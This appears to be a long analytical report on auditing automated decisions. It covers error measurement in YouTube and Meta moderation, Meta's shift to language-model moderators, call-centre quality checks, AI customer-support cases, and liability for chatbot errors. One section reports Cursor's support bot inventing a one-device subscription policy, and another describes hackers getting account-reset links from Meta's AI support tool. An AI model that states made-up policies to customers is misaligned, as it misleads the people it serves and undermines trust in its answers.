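Social media companies have used classifiers, monitors and sampling audits together for years. Users post far more than moderators could read, so most posts go live unread and software finds most of the posts that break the rules. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publish how much they remove and how many users appeal. Meta also estimates how often its removals are wrong. No other industry has such a long public record of decisions made without human review.

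Content moderation is only partly comparable to reviewing AI-written replies. Moderation software checks what users wrote, while a support firm has to check its own model's text. Users usually learn that their posts were removed and can appeal, but a customer who gets a wrong answer may never find out. Platforms also face spammers and scammers who keep changing their methods to avoid detection. The moderation record is most useful to other firms for showing what happens when reviewers leave and how well a company can measure its mistakes afterwards.

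### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos and people decide whether to remove them. In March 2020, the pandemic sent many of those reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's decision to let the software remove videos by itself, even though this would take down more innocent ones. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos online.

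The invented firm would face the same choice if its reviewers all fell ill. With its classifier at the middle setting, it could block all 27,800 flagged replies a month, of which 19,800 are good, or send them all, including 8,000 with serious errors. (These numbers are illustrative, as before.)

The table combines YouTube's success rates with counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The third and last rows are calculated from the others.

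| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 30 | 29 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Users appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. YouTube also says its reviewers used to clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Removals rose by 5.8 million, and much of that increase could be videos that a reviewer would have cleared.

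This natural experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because several things changed at once. YouTube also lowered its threshold for removing videos, knowingly accepting lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The videos people uploaded probably changed during lockdown too. A firm that dropped human review without lowering its threshold might see a smaller rise in mistakes.

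YouTube also limited the consequences of unreviewed decisions. It normally gives a channel a strike when it removes a video for breaking the rules, and closes the channel after three strikes within 90 days. When no person had reviewed the video, it withheld the strike unless it was very confident of the violation. YouTube can restore a video after a successful appeal, and the uploader loses some views, but closing a channel can cut off someone's income. A classifier that misclassifies one cooking video is also likely to misclassify similar ones, so a channel could collect three mistaken strikes. Similarly, a support firm could let software hold a suspicious refund but not close the customer's account.

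### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Half of the appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all removals, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 3.2 million of the removals were for spam, and spammers have little reason to appeal.

Nor does it follow that only the 14 reinstated videos in every 1,000 were mistakes. Some wronged users never appeal. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views at all, so many uploaders may not have cared. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then:

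share of removals that were wrong = share reinstated ÷ chance that a wronged user appeals

If one in five uploaders appealed when YouTube wrongly removed their videos, about 7% of its removals were wrong, or 800,000 videos. If one in 20 appealed, 28% were wrong, or 3.2 million. YouTube's figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

Appeals are better at showing changes in the share of removals that were wrongful. If wronged users were as likely to appeal in the second quarter as in the first, that share roughly doubled, whatever it was initially. But this comparison is valid only if the appeals process stays the same, and Instagram's process changed.

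Instagram's users usually had the option to contest a removal, but the platform recorded no appeals at all between April and June 2020. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared what happened there and on Facebook to posts removed as terrorist content:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instagram: removed | 440,000 | 380,000 |
| Instagram: appealed | 8,100 | 0 |
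| Instagram: restored | 690 | 70 |
| Facebook: removed | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Facebook: restored | 199,200 | 533,000 |

Instagram's removals fell by 14% and its restorations by 90%. Restorations fell even more steeply for images removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. Instagram restored 16,200 of these images after appeals in the first quarter. In the second quarter, it removed about half as many such images and restored ten. EFF concludes that far more wrongly removed content stayed down. This is the most plausible explanation, because the software is very unlikely to have improved that much in three months.

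In the same quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts without prompting from users, about 6% of what it had removed. It may have found a faulty rule and reversed the removals it had caused in bulk, though EFF criticises the company for explaining too little to tell. Either way, a company can find many of its own mistakes if it looks for them. If it relies on complaints instead, it can make its figures look better by making it harder to complain.

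### Meta's audits of its own removals

Checking a random sample of removals avoids the problem, because users don't choose which cases count. Meta publishes the result as precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed posts against the company's policies. Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

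Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than one piece in 1,000 of everything users posted. This rate is much lower because it is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would have considered removing. Precision is the more relevant figure for a user whose post has been removed.

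*Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day combined.

Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled false positives (wrongful removals) for "a very brief period" in late 2025, but didn't say how long that was. At the earlier pace, doubling the mistakes for one day would add about 570,000 wrongful removals but raise the quarter's total by only 1%. Meta could catch such a fault quickly with a daily chart, but outsiders who see only the quarterly figures wouldn't know about it unless the company told them.

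Precision also doesn't measure how many posts a platform misses, so a company can raise it by removing only the most obvious cases. In January 2025, Meta began allowing more speech and trying to make fewer mistakes, and by August it had cut its weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that these changes also increased the amount of violent and graphic content people saw on Facebook. Judging a moderation system therefore requires measuring misses too.

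### Prevalence and the people who label it

Meta measures what its moderation misses by prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. It counts views rather than posts because, as *Hard Questions* (2018) explains, a piece of hate speech that people see a million times in ten minutes does far more harm than one they see ten times in half an hour. To estimate prevalence, Meta samples what people saw and labels how much of it broke the rules. Each of the invented firm's support replies has one reader, so counting views would change little. It would matter for a help article or a search summary, where a single error can reach thousands of people.

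The sample includes posts that neither software nor users ever flagged, which Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives as a main reason for using the measure. An older measure, the proactive rate, is the share of removed content that software finds before a user reports it. For hate speech, it had passed 97% by the time of Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), which points out that the rate doesn't show what the company misses. If software finds 97 of the 100 posts a platform removes, the proactive rate is 97%, even if another 900 violating posts stay up.

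Measured prevalence depends on the people who label the sample. On Instagram, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes to how reviewers work. It had given similar explanations for rises in each of the two previous quarters.

Changes in labelling can easily shift rates this small. Suppose rule-breaking content makes up 0.10% of views and labellers recognise 65% of it. They will report 0.065%. If training teaches them to recognise all of it, the reported figure rises by about half, to 0.10%, even though users see the same content as before. The same rise could happen if training made labellers too strict and they wrongly marked another 35 harmless views in every 100,000. To tell a real change from a change in labelling, Meta could have its newly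 trained labellers relabel some of the previous quarter's sample and publish both results.

This matters more now because Meta is changing its labellers. In March 2026, it announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta would not be the first company to do so. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a random sample of views. As in a stratified audit, the sample includes more of the content that software rates as risky. The researchers also check the model's labels against a reference set.

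AI labelling makes it affordable to measure prevalence more often and in more languages, but the labelling model may miss the same violations as the moderation model. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views are of content that breaks the rules, and a new moderation model prevents 30 of them. Careful human labellers would find the other 70. If a similar model labels the sample instead and misses 60% of those 70, it will find only 28. Prevalence would then appear to have fallen by 72% when it had really fallen by 30%.

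The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers January to June 2026 and doesn't specify how much of the labelling AI did. Prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That is a success for the models if people labelled the samples behind both figures, but if AI labelled only the second, part of the fall could come from the change of labeller. Measured prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms over the same period, so a new labelling method, if there was one, didn't lower every figure. Meta could remove most of the doubt by having people label a fixed sample each quarter.

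### Meta's move to language models

Meta has used automated moderation for years, but in 2026 it began giving language models work that its reviewers had done. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors and published the results of early tests. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. A third system cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities.

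These results are encouraging but hard to generalise from. Meta didn't publish the size of the tests or the rates behind the comparisons, so catching twice as much could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Scams and impersonation also suit software, which can compare thousands of accounts and web addresses. The tests show much less about posts whose meaning depends on irony or local politics.

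Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and uses the model only once the model consistently does better than existing methods. Meta then monitors it for changes in performance. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year, according to people familiar with the plans cited in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. For some types of content, requests for human review could fall by more than 90% by the end of December. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

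Some coverage of Meta's plan confused review requests with reviewers. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff, although the article is about review tasks. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) correctly limits the target to the workload for specific formats. The share of requests automated can be much larger than the share of reviewer hours saved, because a company will usually automate the easy cases first. If the easy half of requests takes a reviewer 20 seconds each and the hard half takes a minute each, automating the easy half saves only a quarter of the hours.

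Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta also cut staff, including people who did moderation work. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. One user, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta disabled her accounts for alleged fraud. A week after she appealed, Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, but Meta says people make the final decision in such cases.

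Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* had asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain why appeals failed to correct the mistakes. The affected users also had no way to know which generation of software had banned them.

In November, Meta employees made broader complaints to *The Guardian*. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), they said that AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts it should have left up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms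 in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the cases it hears about, so the increase may simply reflect the group becoming better known.

Meta responded with average results from its latest tests, in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would wrongly remove 87 posts and correctly remove 990 instead of 900. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. This improvement is modest but worthwhile, especially at a lower cost.

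Both sides could be right. If 70% of the reviewers' mistakes were on English posts, AI could make 30% fewer mistakes in English and 27% more in other languages, and the total would still fall by 13%. The total could also rise even if the AI is more accurate in every language. Software that costs less per decision can examine more posts, and if it made twice as many decisions with 13% fewer mistakes per decision, it would make 74% more mistakes. A comparison of first decisions also doesn't address the complaint that mistakes have become harder to reverse.

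### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a blind comparison. Meta could send a random sample of posts to both the AI and its usual human reviewers, then have independent people judge the posts without knowing who had decided what. Meta would need to report wrongful removals separately from missed violations, and break both down by language and type of violation.

Comparing the error rates of human and AI removals would cost very little. If people are wrong in 10% of removals and AI in 8.7%, about 8,000 removals from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. With two labellers each spending a minute on every post, at $30 an hour, the comparison would cost about $16,000 per language. Posts that take longer to judge would cost more, but the total would still be tiny compared with savings of billions.

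Account bans need a separate comparison. Meta's precision figure measures decisions about content, so even 99% precision wouldn't show how often Meta disables the wrong accounts. Figures on appeals would help answer the employees' other complaint. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* already gives the number of posts appealed and restored under individual policies. The report would be more informative if it also showed how long appeals took, how many a person decided, and whether software or a reviewer made the original decision.

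Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) lists recommendations from independent advisers, including a request for the prevalence of certain violations in particular parts of the world. Meta planned to adopt some of the recommendations and considered a few unworkable. Its precision figure still combines samples of posts in multiple languages into one global number, so readers can't use it to test the claim that AI does worse outside English.

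Meta's latest report covers the period up to June 2026, before most of the events the employees described. Figures for the second half of 2026 will probably appear around March 2027, since Meta published those for the second half of 2025 in March 2026.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by each official EU language. They must also tell users whether software was involved in a decision, and involve people in handling complaints. Meta moved its global reports from quarterly to twice-yearly in 2026 to match the law's timetable.

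The law doesn't prescribe one way to calculate the error rate, so readers have to check what each platform counted. A platform that divides successful appeals by automated removals will report a much lower figure than one that audits a random sample. By the first method, YouTube's error rate in the spring of 2020 would be 1.4%, but the true rate could easily have been ten times as high. The same method can make moderation in a language look accurate because few of its speakers appeal, perhaps because the appeal form is badly translated.

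Small samples make error rates hard to compare across languages, even with a proper audit. If auditors find ten mistakes in 100 Maltese removals and seven in 100 German ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The DSA also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms have to report the outcomes. These reversals are valuable because the people deciding don't work for the platform, but they are an even more selective sample than ordinary appeals. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. If 1% of the wrongly removed posts are taken to an outside body, along with 0.05% of the rightly removed ones, the body will receive about 50 wrong removals and 48 right ones. It will reverse about half of the decisions it examines, although 95% of the platform's removals were right.

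An outside body's reasons for its decisions are often more useful than its reversal rate. If it keeps restoring the same kind of post, such as news reports that quote a banned group, the platform may be misreading its own rule. An internal audit could miss that, because the auditors would apply the same mistaken reading as the software.

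## What happened in customer service

Customer service had sampling audits long before it had chatbots. Supervisors usually listened to less than 5% of calls and marked each one against a list of questions, such as whether the worker had greeted the customer. *LogiDebrief* (2025), which describes software for reviewing emergency calls, reports that staff at one US 911 centre reviewed 3.32% of calls, or about 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Each review took an average of 11.5 minutes. Reviewing every call at that pace would take more than 70 full-time people.

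### From a few calls to all of them

A supervisor can't reliably judge any one worker from such a small sample. Suppose a worker takes 600 calls a month and a supervisor listens to 20. If the worker handles 10% of calls badly, the supervisor has a 12% chance of hearing none of the bad ones. If the worker handles 5% badly, the chance is 36%. A month in which the supervisor hears no bad calls therefore does little to distinguish the two workers.

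Software that scores every call removes this luck. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) describes a contact centre system that replaced manual sampling with automated analysis. Supervisors rated the overall quality of the process 15% better, although this was their own opinion of a new tool. The software also checked whether workers had recorded the right outcome for each call, which a firm needs to know before it trusts its count of solved problems.

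But scoring more calls doesn't correct a consistent mistake in the scoring. If the software marks down a particular way of speaking, the same workers will get low scores every month. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* looks for this kind of bias by holding everything else about a conversation constant, and warns that even small differences in scores can create legal risks for an employer. Scoring can also be less reliable on longer calls. In *LogiDebrief*, the success rate of Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, fell from about 78% to 42% as calls got longer within the usual range, and to 10% for unusually long calls. Newer models are probably more reliable, but a firm should still test its scoring software on its longest conversations.

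Monitoring can also change how people work. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* describes a study in which the psychologist Devasheesh Bhave analysed three months of quality assessments from a call centre. More frequent monitoring was associated with better performance, though this doesn't prove that the monitoring caused the improvement. Bhave's explanation is that people who don't know which calls will count have a reason to take care over all of them. Monitoring may also make the work more stressful. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) notes that call centres are known for heavy electronic monitoring and cites earlier research that ranked the job among the ten most stressful in the world.

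A chatbot doesn't perform better because a supervisor might be listening, so a firm that replaces a worker with one loses whatever deterrent effect its audits had.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, gave most of its customer chats to an AI assistant in early 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of the total, and took less than two minutes on average to resolve them, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Klarna claimed the assistant did the work of 700 people. The company later said that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Klarna had also laid off workers and paused hiring.

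Those are all Klarna's own figures. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It recited the company's documents and quickly passed the conversation to a person, though Orosz praised it for not inventing anything. An assistant like this is fairly safe, but customers with difficult questions still depend on the people it passes them to.

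In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality". He said Klarna would now invest in human support and make sure customers could always reach a person.

Klarna's AI assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, though many people took the news to mean that the company had abandoned AI support. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had started with a pilot of two freelance agents, who could work remotely and choose their hours. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers like these would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through contractors. Most of the new staff would therefore replace other people rather than the AI.

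Siemiatkowski said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year (CX Dive, 2025). This is weak evidence against the assistant, because the number of active users grew by 32% over the same period and quarterly spending per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents.

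In February 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while revenue had doubled, and credited AI with making staff more productive. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't measure the quality of its customer support. Klarna expanded its use of AI further in November, when it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that can find and buy products for customers (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

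### How quality can fall unnoticed

Klarna has not published a figure for the drop in quality its chief executive described. The company said in early 2025 that customer satisfaction had not fallen after the assistant's launch, and later that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions.

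Both accounts could be true. If one customer in ten has a difficult question and satisfaction in that group falls from 80% to 60%, the overall figure drops by only two points. Faster answers for everyone else could easily offset that drop. Klarna would have been more likely to notice the problem if it had tracked satisfaction by type of question, how many customers asked for a person, and how long they waited.

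Comparing the assistant directly with human agents can also mislead, because the assistant gets the easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones. If half their cases are hard, their average is 75%. An assistant that handles only easy questions and satisfies 75% of customers would match that average, even though human agents would do 15 points better on the same questions.

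A firm can make the comparison fair by sending a small, random share of customers straight to a person. To detect a fall in satisfaction from 80% to 75%, it would usually need about 1,100 survey answers from each group. If one customer in ten answers the survey, the firm would have to send 11,000 chats to people, about 0.5% of the chats Klarna's assistant handled in its first month. The firm should also compare repeat contacts and cancelled accounts, since customers who answer surveys may not be typical.

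The word "resolved" causes a further problem. Some systems count a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying and doesn't ask for a person. A customer who has given up does exactly the same. Suppose, as before, that 30% of the invented firm's customers who receive a serious error get in touch again within a week. If the firm counted silence as success, it would record the other 7,000 serious errors each month as solved problems. (The numbers are illustrative.)

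The table shows which common measures can tell the two apart.

| Measure | Customer whose problem was solved | Customer who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation marked as resolved | Yes | Often yes |
| Length of conversation | Short | Often short |
| Repeat contact within a week | Rarely | Rarely |
| Satisfaction survey | Good score, if answered | Bad score, if answered |
| Later records | Refund paid or login restored | Nothing changed |
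| Follow-up call to a random sample | Confirms the solution | Reveals the failure |

Klarna's 25% fall in repeat issues is encouraging but ambiguous. Better answers would reduce repeat contacts, but so would customers giving up. Customers may also switch from chat to telephone or email, and a firm that counts only repeat chats will miss those contacts.

The last two rows of the table are harder to misread. If a customer asks for a refund the policy allows and the chat is marked resolved, the payment system should show a refund. Software can check this for every conversation at almost no cost. For questions that leave no such record, the firm can call 300 customers a month and ask whether their problem was solved. At five minutes a call and $30 an hour, that would cost $750 a month, plus the time spent on calls nobody answers.

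### The Instagram account thefts

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised that the assistant would answer questions, carry out some requests, including password resets, and typically respond in under five seconds. Most people who gave feedback reported a good experience.

Within weeks, hackers were using Meta's AI support to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the account recovery system sent password reset links without properly checking that the person asking owned the account. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could together sell for more than half a million dollars.

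The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The true number is probably lower, because Meta's letter describes its count as an upper limit. Meta counted users who had no two-factor login, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of these users may have reset their own passwords to recover their accounts.

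News reports disagree about how long the thefts lasted. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, calls the abuse "months-long", while The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) gives both "nearly seven weeks" and "for months". Meta's notice to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), gives the dates as 17 April to 31 May, which is 44 days, or a little over six weeks.

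People also disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares chatbots to human support staff, whom criminals can also talk into giving them access to an account. Meta says that the tool worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code. If so, a model that was harder to fool might have made no difference.

Either way, the most reliable safeguard would have been an identity check that the chatbot could not waive, built into ordinary software like the fixed limits on refunds. Some users already had such a check in two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and the hackers said their method failed on those accounts.

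A very cheap test before launch could have revealed the missing check. Testers would ask for access to an account that didn't belong to them and expect the system to refuse. They wouldn't need random sampling, because with the check missing from the code, the test should fail almost every time. If the system had also warned the owner through their existing contact details and waited 24 hours, many owners could have stopped the theft, although people who really were locked out would have had to wait another day.

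The other replacements for human review would have struggled to catch the thefts. An output classifier would have found no insult, invented policy or false statement in a polite message confirming that a link was on its way. A person approving each reset would have seen the same plausible request. Their review would have been expensive, and it would not have stopped the thefts unless their screen also showed whether the requester owned the account.

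An auditor would have had the same difficulty. Suppose the tool handled a million recoveries during those 44 days. About 2% would have been thefts, so a random sample of 300 would be large enough to include about six. An auditor who read only the conversations would probably pass all six, because a thief and a forgetful owner ask for the same thing. With the account records too, the auditor could see that nothing connected the requester to the account. One such case should be enough to shut down the tool, since no reset should go through without that connection.

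Ordinary service measures could have made the thefts look like good work. A thief who received a link in five seconds had no reason to complain or contact support again, so the conversation would count as a fast resolution. Any complaints would have to come from the real owners. If all 20,225 cases were thefts, about 460 people a day were losing their accounts, but 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims said they could not escalate their problem to a person.

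An automated monitor that could see what happened to an account after the reset had the best chance of detecting the thefts once they began. Meta apparently had software that could do this. In its March announcement, it described an AI system that had prevented an account theft by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta doesn't explain in its notices why similar software failed to expose the flaw for six weeks. The company says it discovered the flaw on 31 May, the day word of the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram.

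Meta switched off the tool that day, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users prove their identity before they could log in again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar systems on its other platforms. Despite the thefts, in August Meta made an AI assistant the main source of help for developers who build on its platforms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option*).

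### An invented policy at Cursor

Other failures have been easier to spot from the text. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed to ask why, a support bot that signed its messages "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy, and a technical fault had caused the logouts. The answer spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised, and Cursor began to label AI-written support emails.

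When Air Canada's chatbot earlier misstated a refund rule, the airline had a written policy that contradicted the answer. Cursor's bot, by contrast, was asked about a fault so new that probably no help article covered it. A firm can reduce this risk by sending any question to a person when the software finds no relevant source, instead of letting the model suggest an explanation. A classifier that checks replies against the company's policies should also have flagged the Cursor bot's reply, since no policy supported it.

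The case also shows why the loss from one error is hard to estimate in advance. A false answer about a single subscription would normally put about $20 a month at risk. This one reached thousands of people who had never contacted Cursor's support team, any of whom might have been planning to use a second computer.

### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were actually increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

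A simple calculation would have raised doubts. Forty-five people who each work 38 hours provide 1,710 hours a week. For 2,000 fewer calls to save that much time, each call would have to take about 51 minutes of paid work, including breaks and time between calls. The bank may have expected the bot to take over many more calls later, but that would have been a reason to wait and see whether it did.

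The remaining calls may also take longer, because a bot tends to take over the easy cases first, as Meta's moderation models do. If a manager cut staff in proportion to the drop in calls, customers with difficult problems would wait in a queue.

### Where AI support has worked

Companies report many successes, but they usually measure speed. In a typical example, PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes how a L'Oréal adviser issuing a discount code used to click through about 15 screens in 10 minutes, and now types a prompt instead. The saving is believable because the AI replaces tedious clicking and an adviser still decides what to ask for. The 64% figure doesn't show whether customers got better answers.

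The best-known independent evidence is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies, so the study could compare agents who had the tool with those who didn't yet. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

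Customers also treated the agents more politely and asked for a manager less often. These are useful signs of quality because, unlike a resolution count, they don't depend on how the company closes its cases. Agents who had used the tool for some time remained faster when it broke down, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will stop junior staff from gaining the experience they need to check its work.

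In that study, people could edit or ignore every suggestion, so it is much stronger evidence for AI drafting than for chatbots that answer alone. Evidence that such chatbots succeed still comes largely from companies such as Klarna, which have the data to run a randomised comparison with human agents but have mostly published averages.

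## Making someone pay for errors

A company has little reason to look for its chatbot's mistakes if its customers bear the cost. Lawmakers could require a person to review every reply, or they could make the company liable, so that it pays for the harm and decides for itself how to prevent errors. In theory, liability protects customers nearly as well for much less money, but it works only if customers are usually compensated for their losses.

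### Letting the firm choose its checks

Suppose each serious error costs a customer of the invented firm $150, perhaps because she buys headphones she can't return. If the firm has to repay every such customer in full, the $150 becomes its own loss, and it can use its break-even rule to decide how carefully to check.

Moving the classifier described earlier from its middle setting to flagging anything doubtful costs the firm $86 for each extra error corrected, less than the $150 claim it avoids. Reading every reply would correct another 350 errors, but at $1,132 each, well above the cost of a claim. The firm therefore reviews 207,500 replies a month for about $104,000, and 3,350 errors still reach customers. A law requiring review of every reply would reduce those errors to 3,000, but the firm would spend another $396,000 a month to prevent $52,500 of harm.

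Liability also lets the firm replace human review with something cheaper, such as a better model or a cap on refunds. A law that required human review would keep the firm paying for it even after a new model had eliminated most of the errors.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, the firm pays for every harmful error, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a test for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if:

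B < P × L

Here B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss if harm occurs. Most precautions prevent only some accidents, so P is better read as the reduction in the probability of harm. For review of AI output, this reduction is the error rate times the catch rate. Hand's test is then the break-even rule with the customer's loss instead of the firm's.

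Suppose the firm uses the middle setting and a customer sues. Her lawyer could point out that flagging anything doubtful would have cost another $90,000 a month and prevented 1,050 errors that did $157,500 of harm. By Hand's test, the firm was negligent. The lawyer could not make the same argument for reading every reply, because that would cost far more than the harm it prevents.

If courts know all these numbers, strict liability and negligence lead the firm to the same checks. But strict liability makes the firm pay about $500,000 a month for the 3,350 errors that remain, while negligence leaves that loss with customers. Under negligence, a firm that has met the standard of care can double its volume, and double the harm, without paying any more compensation.

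Negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because a judge has to know which checks were available, what they cost and how many errors they would have caught. Many firms have never measured this. Under strict liability the judge doesn't need to know it, but customers have less reason to be careful, since they get their money back whether or not they were.

### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

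The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in a 1984 article. Liability has an advantage when a firm understands its risks better than a regulator does, as is usually the case with the firm's own chatbot. It fails when victims don't sue or the firm can't pay.

Few people harmed by a bad support reply are likely to sue. Some never learn that they lost anything. Others discover the mistake but have no copy of the conversation, or decide that $150 isn't worth several evenings of paperwork.

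Suppose the invented firm loses only what its customers recover. At the middle setting, checking flagged replies costs about $13,900 a month and prevents 5,600 errors, which would have cost customers $840,000. The firm keeps the check only if more than about 1.7% of customers would recover their loss, because below that rate the check costs more than the losses it prevents for the firm. Those prevented losses come to $42,000 if 5% of customers would recover, but only $8,400 if 1% would.

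A firm that drops the middle setting may still find a cheaper setting worthwhile. The table shows the firm's best choice at different recovery rates.

| Customers who recover their loss | Cost of an error to the firm | Firm's best choice | Errors that reach customers |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100% | $150 | Flag anything doubtful | 3,350 |
| 5% | $7.50 | Middle setting | 4,400 |
| 1% | $1.50 | Flag only the worst | 5,800 |
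| 0.5% | $0.75 | No check | 10,000 |

At 1%, customers lose $870,000 a month and the firm repays $8,700 of it. The table leaves out lost business and legal fees, which give a real firm more reasons to check.

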